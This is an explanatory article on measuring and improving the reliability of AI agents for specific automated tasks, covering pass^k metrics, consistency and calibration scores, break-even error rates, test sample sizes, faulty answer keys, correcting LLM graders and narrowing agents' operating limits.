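# Making AI systems reliable enough to automate specific tasks

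## What reliability means and how it differs from capability

An AI system's capability is what it can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Its reliability is how dependably it does those things. A reliable system works the same way each time, keeps working under ordinary disturbances, and fails in ways that people can foresee and that do limited harm. A system may be able to handle refunds or update insurance claims but still fail too often, or too unpredictably, for its owner to leave it unsupervised. Engineers make systems reliable enough one application at a time, often with methods that don't change the system's underlying ability.

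Much of the recent work concerns agents. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. For example, it might look up an order, read the returns policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. The model, usually a large language model, only produces text. Surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, feeds it inputs, carries out the tool calls it requests and returns the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, states explicitly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also includes data, memory and human oversight in the system. In one of its examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it.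 The repair goes wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents, A and B, handle the same 1,000 customer requests, and each succeeds on 90% of attempts. Agent A always completes the same 900 and fails the other 100. Agent B has a 90% chance of completing any given request on each attempt. Running every request once and reporting the average would not distinguish them. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies report only that average, too often from a single run.

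Repeated attempts separate the two, and researchers use a pair of measures to describe the result. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Its counterpart pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

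and the score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks. Agent A has p = 1 on nine requests in ten and p = 0 on the rest, so over eight attempts both measures come to 0.90. Agent B has p = 0.9 throughout. Its pass@8 falls short of 1 by one part in a hundred million, while its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. Fewer than half of the requests would go right eight times running.

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where software tests can pick out a correct program from many attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, added pass^k because a service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released that year, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, as for Agent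 B, and 61% if its failures had been as fixed as Agent A's. Real agents fall between these extremes.

Where they fall varies a good deal. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to a program, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the company's records in exactly the right state. The table shows the results for four of the models.

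| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed | Tasks solved every time | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than a point in average success on this test, but GPT-6 Astra is more consistent and Kimi-K3 has the wider capability. On 378 of the 507 tasks, GPT-6 Astra behaved like Agent A, getting the same result in all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 did so on only 99.

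These figures depend slightly on how they are estimated, since nobody observes p directly. From n runs with c successes, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from c. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). For a task with 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 0.35, whereas raising the observed rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 0.43. This simpler method overestimates pass^k on average. Li and colleagues chose it for their all-20 figures because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which leaves little to compare on hard tasks. With the unbiased estimate, Kimi-K3's 17.6% would be 13.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's 46.9% would be 45.6%.

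Which agent is more useful depends on whether an automatic test can recognise a correct output. With such a test, Agent B can retry until its output passes, while retrying doesn't help Agent A. Without one, Agent A looks more useful, because its owner could give it only the requests it always completes. But the owner would need to tell in advance whether a new request is one of those, and a record of repeated runs on old requests isn't enough to determine that.

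### The four parts of reliability

Engineers defined reliability long before AI agents existed. In dependable computing, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system's service, reliability is the chance that a system will do its job without failing over a stated time and in stated conditions. Aviation and nuclear power developed detailed practices to address the same concern. For example, aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and nuclear engineers model the ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on these fields to divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety (meaning limited harm). They also measured 15 models and found that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy.

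An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way under the same conditions. An airline's agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund on three attempts out of five and refuses the identical request on the other two. The airline then treats customers in the same situation differently and may face a legal claim. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and Agent B 0.64. An agent that failed everything would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. They apply the same idea to the sequence of actions an agent takes and to what each run costs. More consistency is not always better, because a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be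 a poor one.

A system is robust if its performance stays about the same when conditions change in ordinary ways. A booking system lacks robustness if it gets the date right when a traveller asks for a flight to New York on "Friday morning" but wrong when a colleague writes "Friday AM". Researchers test robustness by rewording requests, reordering the fields in a database's answers, or making a tool time out. They then divide the success rate under these disturbances by the normal success rate. The term "reliability" does not always cover robustness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses it only for consistency over time and repetition, and treats robustness as a separate property.

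Predictability is how well people can tell when a system is likely to be wrong. Suppose a code-review program attaches a confidence to each warning, and a team blocks any change that draws a warning with more than 85% confidence. If warnings marked 90% are right only 55% of the time, the team will block many sound changes. This program lacks calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. A calibrated program could still lack discrimination, the ability to separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, if about 70% of its warnings were right and it marked every warning 70%, its confidence would match its average success rate but would not distinguish true warnings from false ones. Selective prediction, in which a system acts only when its confidence is high enough, depends above all on discrimination.

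Limited harm concerns how much damage a system does when it fails. Two file-management agents may each complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting them. Rabanser and colleagues compute the risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of the breach. They deliberately leave this measure out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average score.

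Pan and colleagues add two more properties for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system over time. Recoverability could also count as part of limited harm, since a reversible mistake usually does less damage.

These lists reflect a disagreement about how far the classical definition of reliability already applies to agents. That definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are still ill-defined for agents that may meet any web page, tool or instruction. They offer their measures as a first step towards such a formal account, not a replacement for it. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure,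 stated operating conditions and documented evidence. The two positions are closer when applied to a single application. Nobody can list everything a general assistant will face, but a company that automates refunds can say what counts as a wrong refund, which requests arrive and in what proportions, and under what conditions the agent may act.

### Reviewed and unattended use

How reliable a system must be for a task depends on whether a person checks its outputs before they take effect. In reviewed use, a person reads each output first and corrects or rejects it if necessary. For example, a programmer who gets a bad suggestion from a coding assistant can delete it and lose only a few seconds. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this kind of review. In unattended operation, outputs, including errors, take effect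 without a person checking each one.

If an agent is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects four out of five of its errors, 2% of outcomes are wrong. Without the reviewer, the residual error rate, which is the share of wrong outputs among those that take effect, rises to 10%. How the agent fails also matters more. An error that comes without warning is a nuisance to a reviewer who reads everything anyway, but in an unattended system it reaches the customer.

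Human reviewers also make mistakes, however, which limits how reliable a system that depends on review can be. *READY or Not* (2026), a work on deploying agents in companies, lowered the assumed success rate of reviewers from 90% to 80% and found that the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points. At the lower rate, no policy that let an agent handle any cases itself reached a reliability above 0.775, and 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

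Part of the difficulty is that failed work can look finished. In 81% of the 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had changed some record and closed the conversation normally. In 67%, its last tool call had also returned no explicit error. A supervisor who read only the closing message would have had little reason to object. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes more broadly that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. It argues for supervising agents while they work, because some of their actions are costly or irreversible.

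### Telling the two kinds of method apart

The definitions suggest a working test for classifying methods. A capability method enlarges the set of tasks a system can do at all. Teaching a model a new programming language is one example. A reliability method makes the system do those tasks right more often, shows which outputs are wrong, or limits the harm that wrong outputs do. A cap on the size of refunds is therefore a reliability method, although it may not correct any decisions. Anthropic describes a similar shift in the testing of a single product. Developers begin with tasks the agent mostly fails, to learn whether it can do them at all. Once it passes them regularly, they keep the same tasks to check that it still does them reliably.

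Some common methods are hard to classify as improving either reliability or capability, and the hardest is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen kind of task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on business tasks outside their test set, chosen largely because the untuned model solved them sometimes but not always, roughly between 8% and 90% of the time. Average success on the test rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The choice of training tasks suggests a gain in reliability, but the average doesn't show whether the tuned model solves tasks that the original never solved. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a model's pass@k before training describes repeated attempts by the current system and neither predicts nor limits its performance after training.

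Voting, in which a system answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer, can't produce an answer that the model couldn't give in a single attempt. But voting at every step of a long task may let a system finish work it would otherwise almost never finish, which looks like a new capability from the outside. Longer reasoning, in which a model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers, can make the model more consistent on familiar problems and also let it solve new ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that models built to reason this way were generally more reliable than those that were not, though the gain in accuracy was larger than the gain in reliability.

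## Setting a tolerable error rate and showing that a system meets it

Before a company lets an AI system issue refunds unattended, it has to decide how many wrong refunds it can accept and then test whether the system stays below that limit. The limit depends mainly on what errors cost and how well people do the same work. The amount of testing needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter.

### The break-even error rate

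Suppose a person handles each case at a cost of c_h and gets a share e_h of cases wrong, and each error costs L on average. The expected cost per case is then c_h + e_h·L. An unattended AI system with cost c_a and error rate e has an expected cost of c_a + e·L. The two costs are equal at the break-even error rate

e* = e_h + (c_h − c_a)/L.

Below this rate, automation is cheaper. The second term is the saving per case, converted into the extra errors that it can pay for. Take a human error rate of 2%, a human cost of $5 and an AI cost of $0.10:

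| Loss per error (L) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| $100 | 6.9% |
| $1,000 | 2.49% |
| $10,000 | 2.05% |
| $100,000 | 2.005% |

When errors are cheap, the system can make more than three times as many as a person and still pay for itself. As errors get more expensive, the saving from automation offsets fewer of them, and the system has to match the human error rate. At $10,000 an error, the saving covers an error rate only 0.05 percentage points above the human one. Measuring a human error rate near 2% that precisely would take about 300,000 checked cases, so in practice a company facing such costs needs a system that makes clearly fewer errors than its staff.

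A company that can't estimate L can use the formula to calculate the cost per error at which automation stops saving money. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does this with both savings and errors measured in minutes of work. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but allows three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. In the refund example, a system with a 4% error rate would save money as long as an error costs less than $245.

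The human cost and error rate should be those of the best realistic alternative to full automation, which may be a person who already uses AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that an AI system often has to do better than an unaided person before full automation makes sense, because AI assistance also improves the person's performance. The exception is when the person and the AI rely on largely the same information and the person double-counts it. If an assisted employee costs $3 a case and errs 1% of the time, the AI's break-even error rate drops from 6.9% to 3.9% when an error costs $100, and from 2.05% to 1.03% when an error costs $10,000. The AI's cost per case should include a share of the cost of building, testing and monitoring it.

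The loss per error is usually the hardest number to obtain. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) estimates it for medical diagnosis by multiplying an average malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit. The paper assumes that there is one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, so about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. These inputs give $333 per error, although the paper quotes about $1,000. With the refund example's other figures, the break-even error rate would be 3.5% at $333 per error and 2.5% at $1,000. Both values leave out the harm to patients who never sue, so the resulting error rates might be higher than patients would accept.

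Safeguards can lower L, since many errors do damage only if nothing stops them. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) therefore splits the loss into the chance that a failure causes harm and the severity of that harm. In its hypothetical lending example, 3% of decisions fail and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If the process is highly automated, 85% of failures cause harm and the expected loss is $1,275 per application. Human review of the larger approvals cuts that share to 15% and the expected loss to $225, so review would be worth up to $1,050 per application.

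### When a few errors matter far more than the rest

A single error rate gives all errors equal weight, however much harm they cause. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, calculates how often a robot could hit pedestrians before the cost of the collisions exceeded its revenue of $3.49 per run, ignoring all other costs. The limit is 3.7% of runs if the injuries are minor, 0.52% if they are moderate and 0.12% if they are serious. If the robot hit pedestrians on 1% of runs, the collisions would cost $0.94 per run if the injuries were minor and $28.79 if they were serious.

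The break-even calculation can allow for this by adding up the losses from each kind of error separately. But a rare and very expensive error may not appear in the test used to estimate the rates. An error that happens once in 10,000 cases and costs $1 million adds $100 to the expected cost of every case, 20 times what the person in the refund example charges. A test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no such error. Pan and colleagues consider it common for agents to have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones.

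Averages also let good results on easy items make up for bad results on important ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that this can happen with any weighted average of quality scores. Suppose amounts of money carry 20% of the weight in a document reader's score. A system that reads every amount wrong and everything else perfectly scores 0.8, so it ranks above a system that scores 0.7 on everything, although nobody could use the first system to pay invoices.

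Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount, a dropped minus sign or a wrong account number. The proposal is theoretical and comes with no trial on a real system. A system must meet every limit, and the average is used only to rank those that do. The people responsible for the work set the limits before they see any test results. The break-even formula can guide them, but the extra errors of all kinds must together cost no more than the $4.90 per case that automation saves.

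### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system handles n independent cases without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in a test, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of test cases. Any higher error rate would produce a run of that length without errors less than 5% of the time. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A test without errors therefore never shows that the error rate is zero. The number of error-free cases needed to show that the rate is below a tolerable limit is about 3 divided by that limit.

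| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 6.9% | 42 |
| 2.05% | 145 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that a system is right 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 cases, all checked and all correct. At $5 per human check, the test would cost about $15,000. For aviation's one-in-a-billion targets, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure.

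Lijo applies the rule to the decision to stop checking AI drafts. In the example, a reader needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing that a model has reached this level requires 352 drafts of the same kind without errors.

If some cases fail, the test has to be longer. To show with 90% confidence that a simulated walking robot fails in no more than 5% of trials, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

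A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. With a limit of 0.1%, a system whose true error rate is 0.05% would get through 2,995 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Even a system with a true rate of 0.01% would pass only 74% of the time. A longer test can permit one failure if it has about 4,740 cases, or two if it has about 6,300. The tester has to choose the length and the permitted number of failures in advance, because extending a test after each failure until the result looks acceptable gives a bad system extra chances to pass. Some statistical bounds stay valid however often the tester looks at the results, but they are wider.

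### Related, missing and reused cases

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent. Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so a system that misreads one will probably misread the others. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. If the correlation is 0.5, 3,000 invoices, 30 from each of 100 suppliers, provide as much information as 194 independent invoices. The upper bound after a run with no errors is then 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a run with no errors, so a cautious tester would count each supplier as one case, which gives a bound of 3%. Running the same 150 tasks 20 times doesn't provide 3,000 independent cases either.

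*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) illustrates the difference with a real clean run. Its system translates plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems, and returns any errors found by a rule checker to the AI model for correction. Only 309 of 604 outputs passed the checker at the first attempt, but all 604 passed in the end. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99.51%. But each case pairs a description with one of four models. If all four models received the same descriptions, there were only 151 different ones, and counting each once lowers the bound to 98.0%. Passing also meant only that the output followed the rules of the language, so an output that passed could still describe the wrong system.

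The tester must also decide what counts as one case. A system that reads each field of an invoice correctly 99.9% of the time will get all 20 fields right on only 98% of invoices.

A test result holds only for the kinds of cases that the test sampled. Suppose 5% of a company's invoices are handwritten, the system misreads a tenth of those, and the test set contains none. The system could pass a 0.1% limit and then have an error rate of at least 0.5% in use. A random sample of 3,000 real invoices would have included about 150 handwritten ones and revealed about 15 errors. Testers can also deliberately add cases of a rare kind, as long as they weight the results by how often that kind occurs. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating some tests on difficult conditions, such as corrupted memory or failing tools, because random testing rarely reaches them. The failure rate in such a test is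 not the rate to expect in normal use. Pan and colleagues also hold that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt, model or tool requires retesting the affected parts.

Cases that developers used to improve the system can't serve as the final test. A developer who rewrites a prompt until 200 cases all pass has fitted the prompt to those cases, and the system may do worse on new ones. Choosing between versions creates a similar problem. Suppose a team tests 20 versions, each with an error rate exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

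One remedy is to choose the version on one set of cases and test it once on another set that nobody has used. Lonkar adds that if the version fails, the team must not relax the version's settings in response to the errors it has seen. The other is to require stronger evidence from every version. If the team divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the 20 versions, each needs 117 error-free cases instead of 59 to meet a 5% error limit. The same correction applies when one system has to meet several limits at once.

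Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use a refined version of this correction. In their system, one AI model drafts an answer, a second model scores it, and drafts with low scores go back for revision. The team must set the score an answer needs to go out without human review and the number of attempts allowed. Experts judge a sample of the answers that would have gone out. The method approves only combinations of these settings whose error rate it can show is below the tolerance, then picks the one that automates the most. In a trial on questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The share of questions answered without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts judged more answers. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the tolerance or automated at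 most 1.3% of the questions.

### Running the tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested consistency and robustness by running each task in several ways:

- **Repeated runs.** They ran each task five times with the same instructions. Where possible they set the temperature, which controls the deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. They note that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to do their best work.
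- **Reworded instructions.** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the way people actually type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Each version had to keep all the original information.
- **Changed formats.** They renamed fields in the tools' responses, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", and changed times from 14:00 to 2:00 PM.
- **Tool faults.** They made 20% of tool calls go wrong, mostly through timeouts, server errors and limits on the number of requests.

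The last test is milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About 2% of calls therefore end in a fault that the agent has to handle, so an agent that makes ten calls per task would meet at least one such fault in about 19% of tasks. A company whose own tools fail more often or for longer would need a harsher test.

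Outcome consistency is then the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, with p estimated as the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each and succeeds 5, 4, 3 and 0 times. The tasks score 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1, so the agent's consistency is 0.60. With so few runs, the measure overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average.

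To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They then calculated two scores from the answers. For the calibration error, they sorted the tasks into groups with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|,

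where n_b is the number of tasks in the group and N the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c_i, as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)².

Lower is better for both, although Rabanser and colleagues report one minus each score so that higher is better. Imagine three agents that each get 12 of 20 tasks right but express their confidence differently:

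| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% on every task | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on ten tasks (9 right), 30% on ten (3 right) | 0 | 0.15 |

The calibration error identifies the overconfident agent but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The Brier score also reflects the last agent's better discrimination. Lonkar warns that a low overall calibration error can hide poor calibration on particular kinds of cases, and recommends calculating the error separately for the critical ones.

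### Wrong answer keys

All these measures depend on knowing which outputs are right. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. If all 24 rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score 52%. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks and compared the results with those on the full set. Success rates rose for all agents, and calibration improved most clearly, because the faulty tasks had made agents that were right look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve; an agent marked wrong every time because of a faulty answer key still counts as perfectly consistent.

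In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues looked for such errors in 15 older benchmarks. Many researchers had stopped using these because the best models scored around 90 to 95%, and attributed the remaining failures to faults in the questions. The team gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer keys and removed 662 of the 3,662 questions because they were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They removed none from two logic benchmarks, 26 of 300 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 352 of 600 from a set of questions about images. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

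On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures. But for most kinds of task, no model of early 2025 got a perfect score even on the cleaned versions. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. The faulty questions had hidden repeatable mistakes like this one. The cleaning method still misses any wrong answer key that all the models agree with.

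Errors in the answer keys matter more when the limit is stricter. If 1% of the keys in a 3,000-case test are wrong, a perfect system could appear to fail 30 times, while a 0.1% limit allows no failures in a test of that size. Someone therefore has to examine every apparent failure by hand. They also have to check a sample of the apparent successes, because wrong keys can hide real errors.

### Correcting an automatic grader

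Human checking is expensive, so many teams use a language model to grade outputs. Such graders are often biased, for example towards long or confident answers. Grading more outputs reduces the random error in the result but leaves the bias unchanged. A method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the bias on a small sample that people have also graded and subtracts it:

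corrected error rate = grader's error rate on the large sample − average of (grader's verdict − human verdict) on the small sample,

where a verdict is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased and gives a formula for its variance.

Suppose an AI grader marks 8% of 2,000 outputs as wrong. People check a separate 200 outputs and find 20 errors. The grader flags 16 of the same 200, missing five real errors and raising one false alarm. It therefore underestimates the error rate by 2 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the system is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 2.7 points either way. The 200 human verdicts alone would also give 10%, but with a margin of 4.2 points, and people would have to check about 490 outputs to match the smaller margin. The uncorrected grader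 would give 8% with a margin of only 1.2 points, and that interval excludes the corrected estimate of 10%.

Researchers have since adapted the method to various kinds of evaluation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to search results, where people judge individual documents but the score is for the whole query. The paper tests this extension on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops another bias correction and finds that, if the LLM grader is accurate enough, the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from human grading alone.

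Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built a software package that applies the correction to small tests. One demonstration compares three models on 80 items each with 25 human labels, and the package requires at least 15. Many researchers skip the correction and use the grader's scores directly once they have checked that it agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

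The correction helps least when errors are very rare. If people check 200 outputs and find no error that the grader missed, the grader could still be missing errors in up to 1.5% of outputs, by the 3/n rule. A company that needs to show an error rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 human checks to rule out missed errors at that level, however many outputs the grader has marked.

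## Narrowing the task and limiting what errors can damage

Before anyone checks an output, developers can reduce errors by narrowing the task to exclude cases and decisions that the system is likely to get wrong. They can also restrict what the system can change, so that a wrong decision does less harm. In the break-even calculation, narrowing the task lowers the error rate, and restricting changes lowers the loss per error. Both measures usually require more programming or leave some cases for people to handle.

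### Operating limits

Operating limits are the stated conditions under which a system may act. Engineers of driverless cars call them the operational design domain. An online shop might let its refund agent act only on card payments of up to $200 for a single item bought in the last 30 days, and send all other refund requests to staff.

Suppose 700 of every 1,000 requests meet these conditions, and the agent gets 1% of those wrong and 20% of the other 300. If it handles all 1,000, it makes 67 errors, a rate of 6.7%. If it handles only the 700, its error rate falls to 1%, but the shop still pays people to handle the other 300.

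This works only if the system recognises the cases outside its limits. Ordinary code can check limits on price, date and payment method against the order record. Other limits depend on what a message means. The shop may want a person to handle any complaint that mentions an injury, and recognising those takes a language model, which will miss some. If a tenth of the 300 excluded requests get through, the agent makes 13 errors in 730 cases, an error rate of 1.8% instead of the intended 1%. Tests therefore have to include requests from outside the limits to measure how many get through. It is safer to list what the agent may handle than what it may not, because requests nobody anticipated then go to staff by default.

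The requests left to the agent are also easier for people. If an error costs $1,000 and staff get 2% of all requests wrong, the break-even rate from the previous section is 2.49%, and an agent with a 1.8% error rate seems good enough. But if staff get only 0.5% of the simple requests wrong, the break-even rate for those requests is 0.99%, and the agent's error rate is too high.

### Fixed steps, ordinary code and set formats

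An agent that can plan freely decides which tools to call and in what order. In a fixed workflow, a programmer makes those decisions in advance. The refund software might always look up the order, ask the model which item the customer is returning and why, check the request against the policy, calculate the amount, issue the refund and ask the model to write a reply. The model can't skip the policy check or pay twice, because it doesn't control those steps. Separate steps are also easier to test, and the system can run each one several times and use the most common answer.

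*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent works out how to complete each stage, but the stages are fixed. But a system designed this way handles only what its designers foresaw. For example, a request to exchange one shirt and return another doesn't fit the refund workflow, so a programmer has to add a branch or a person has to handle it.

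Arithmetic and look-ups don't need a language model. If a customer returns a $40 shirt bought with a 15% discount and 8% sales tax, the refund is $40 × 0.85 × 1.08 = $36.72. Code will give that result every time, while a model may occasionally omit the discount. The model then only has to identify the returned item, but if it picks the wrong one, the code will calculate the refund for that item instead. Programmers also have to update the code whenever the pricing rules change.

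The code can use the model's answer only if it arrives in a set format, such as an order number, an item number and one reason from a list. A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software can block any token that would break the format, so the model can't return a malformed answer. The answer can still be wrong, and a strict format can even cause errors. If the list of reasons contains only "damaged", "wrong size" and "late", the model has to misdescribe a parcel that never arrived. Adding a "none of these" option lets the software send such cases to staff.

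### Approved documents and the application's own data

A model may have seen thousands of returns policies in training without seeing the shop's current one. Retrieval addresses this by searching a set of approved documents and adding the relevant passages to the model's input. The developer then instructs the model to answer only from those passages.

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. At one company with strict safety rules, retrieval worked for direct questions about well-organised documents but not for complex questions that involved requirements, regulations and code together. A version that stored the links between documents did better, but staff had to define in advance what it should cover for each use. Another company found it laborious to keep its document database up to date with changing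 code. The refund agent may need only one passage to answer "Can I return a sale item?" but three to answer a question about a sale item bought with a gift card over the holidays, and the search may find only two of them.

The shop could also fine-tune a model on its past refund decisions. The model might then learn things that no document contains, such as which photographs of damage staff usually accept, but it would also pick up the staff's mistakes. Teams told Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues that fine-tuning took substantial work and that they had to repeat it when the underlying model changed. One company told Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues that adapting models to its own programming languages was expensive and had limited success. That company ran smaller models on its own computers to protect confidential data, and these were less capable than the large commercial ones to begin with.

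Fine-tuning was more common where speed mattered. In the Berkeley-led study, three of the four systems with explicit limits on response time used it, though Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this group is very small.

### How companies build agents in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* is one of the few detailed studies of how often companies use these methods. Between April and November 2025, its researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilot use. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. These systems covered 26 fields, with finance, technology and corporate services the most common. Survey respondents could skip questions, so the three best-known results come from different and much smaller groups:

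| Result | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The team uses a model without retraining it | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
| The team relies mainly on human evaluation | 74% | 31 survey respondents |

Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margins of error would be about 12, 20 and 15 percentage points. Respondents could choose several evaluation methods, so the last result is the share who used human evaluation, not necessarily the share who relied on it most. About half used a language model as a grader, and 39% combined one with human checks.

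The interviews show the same preference for control. Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows. Only one let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes can't affect the real one. Fifteen teams had no formal set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, expert opinion or comparisons between versions in live use. Some kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows.

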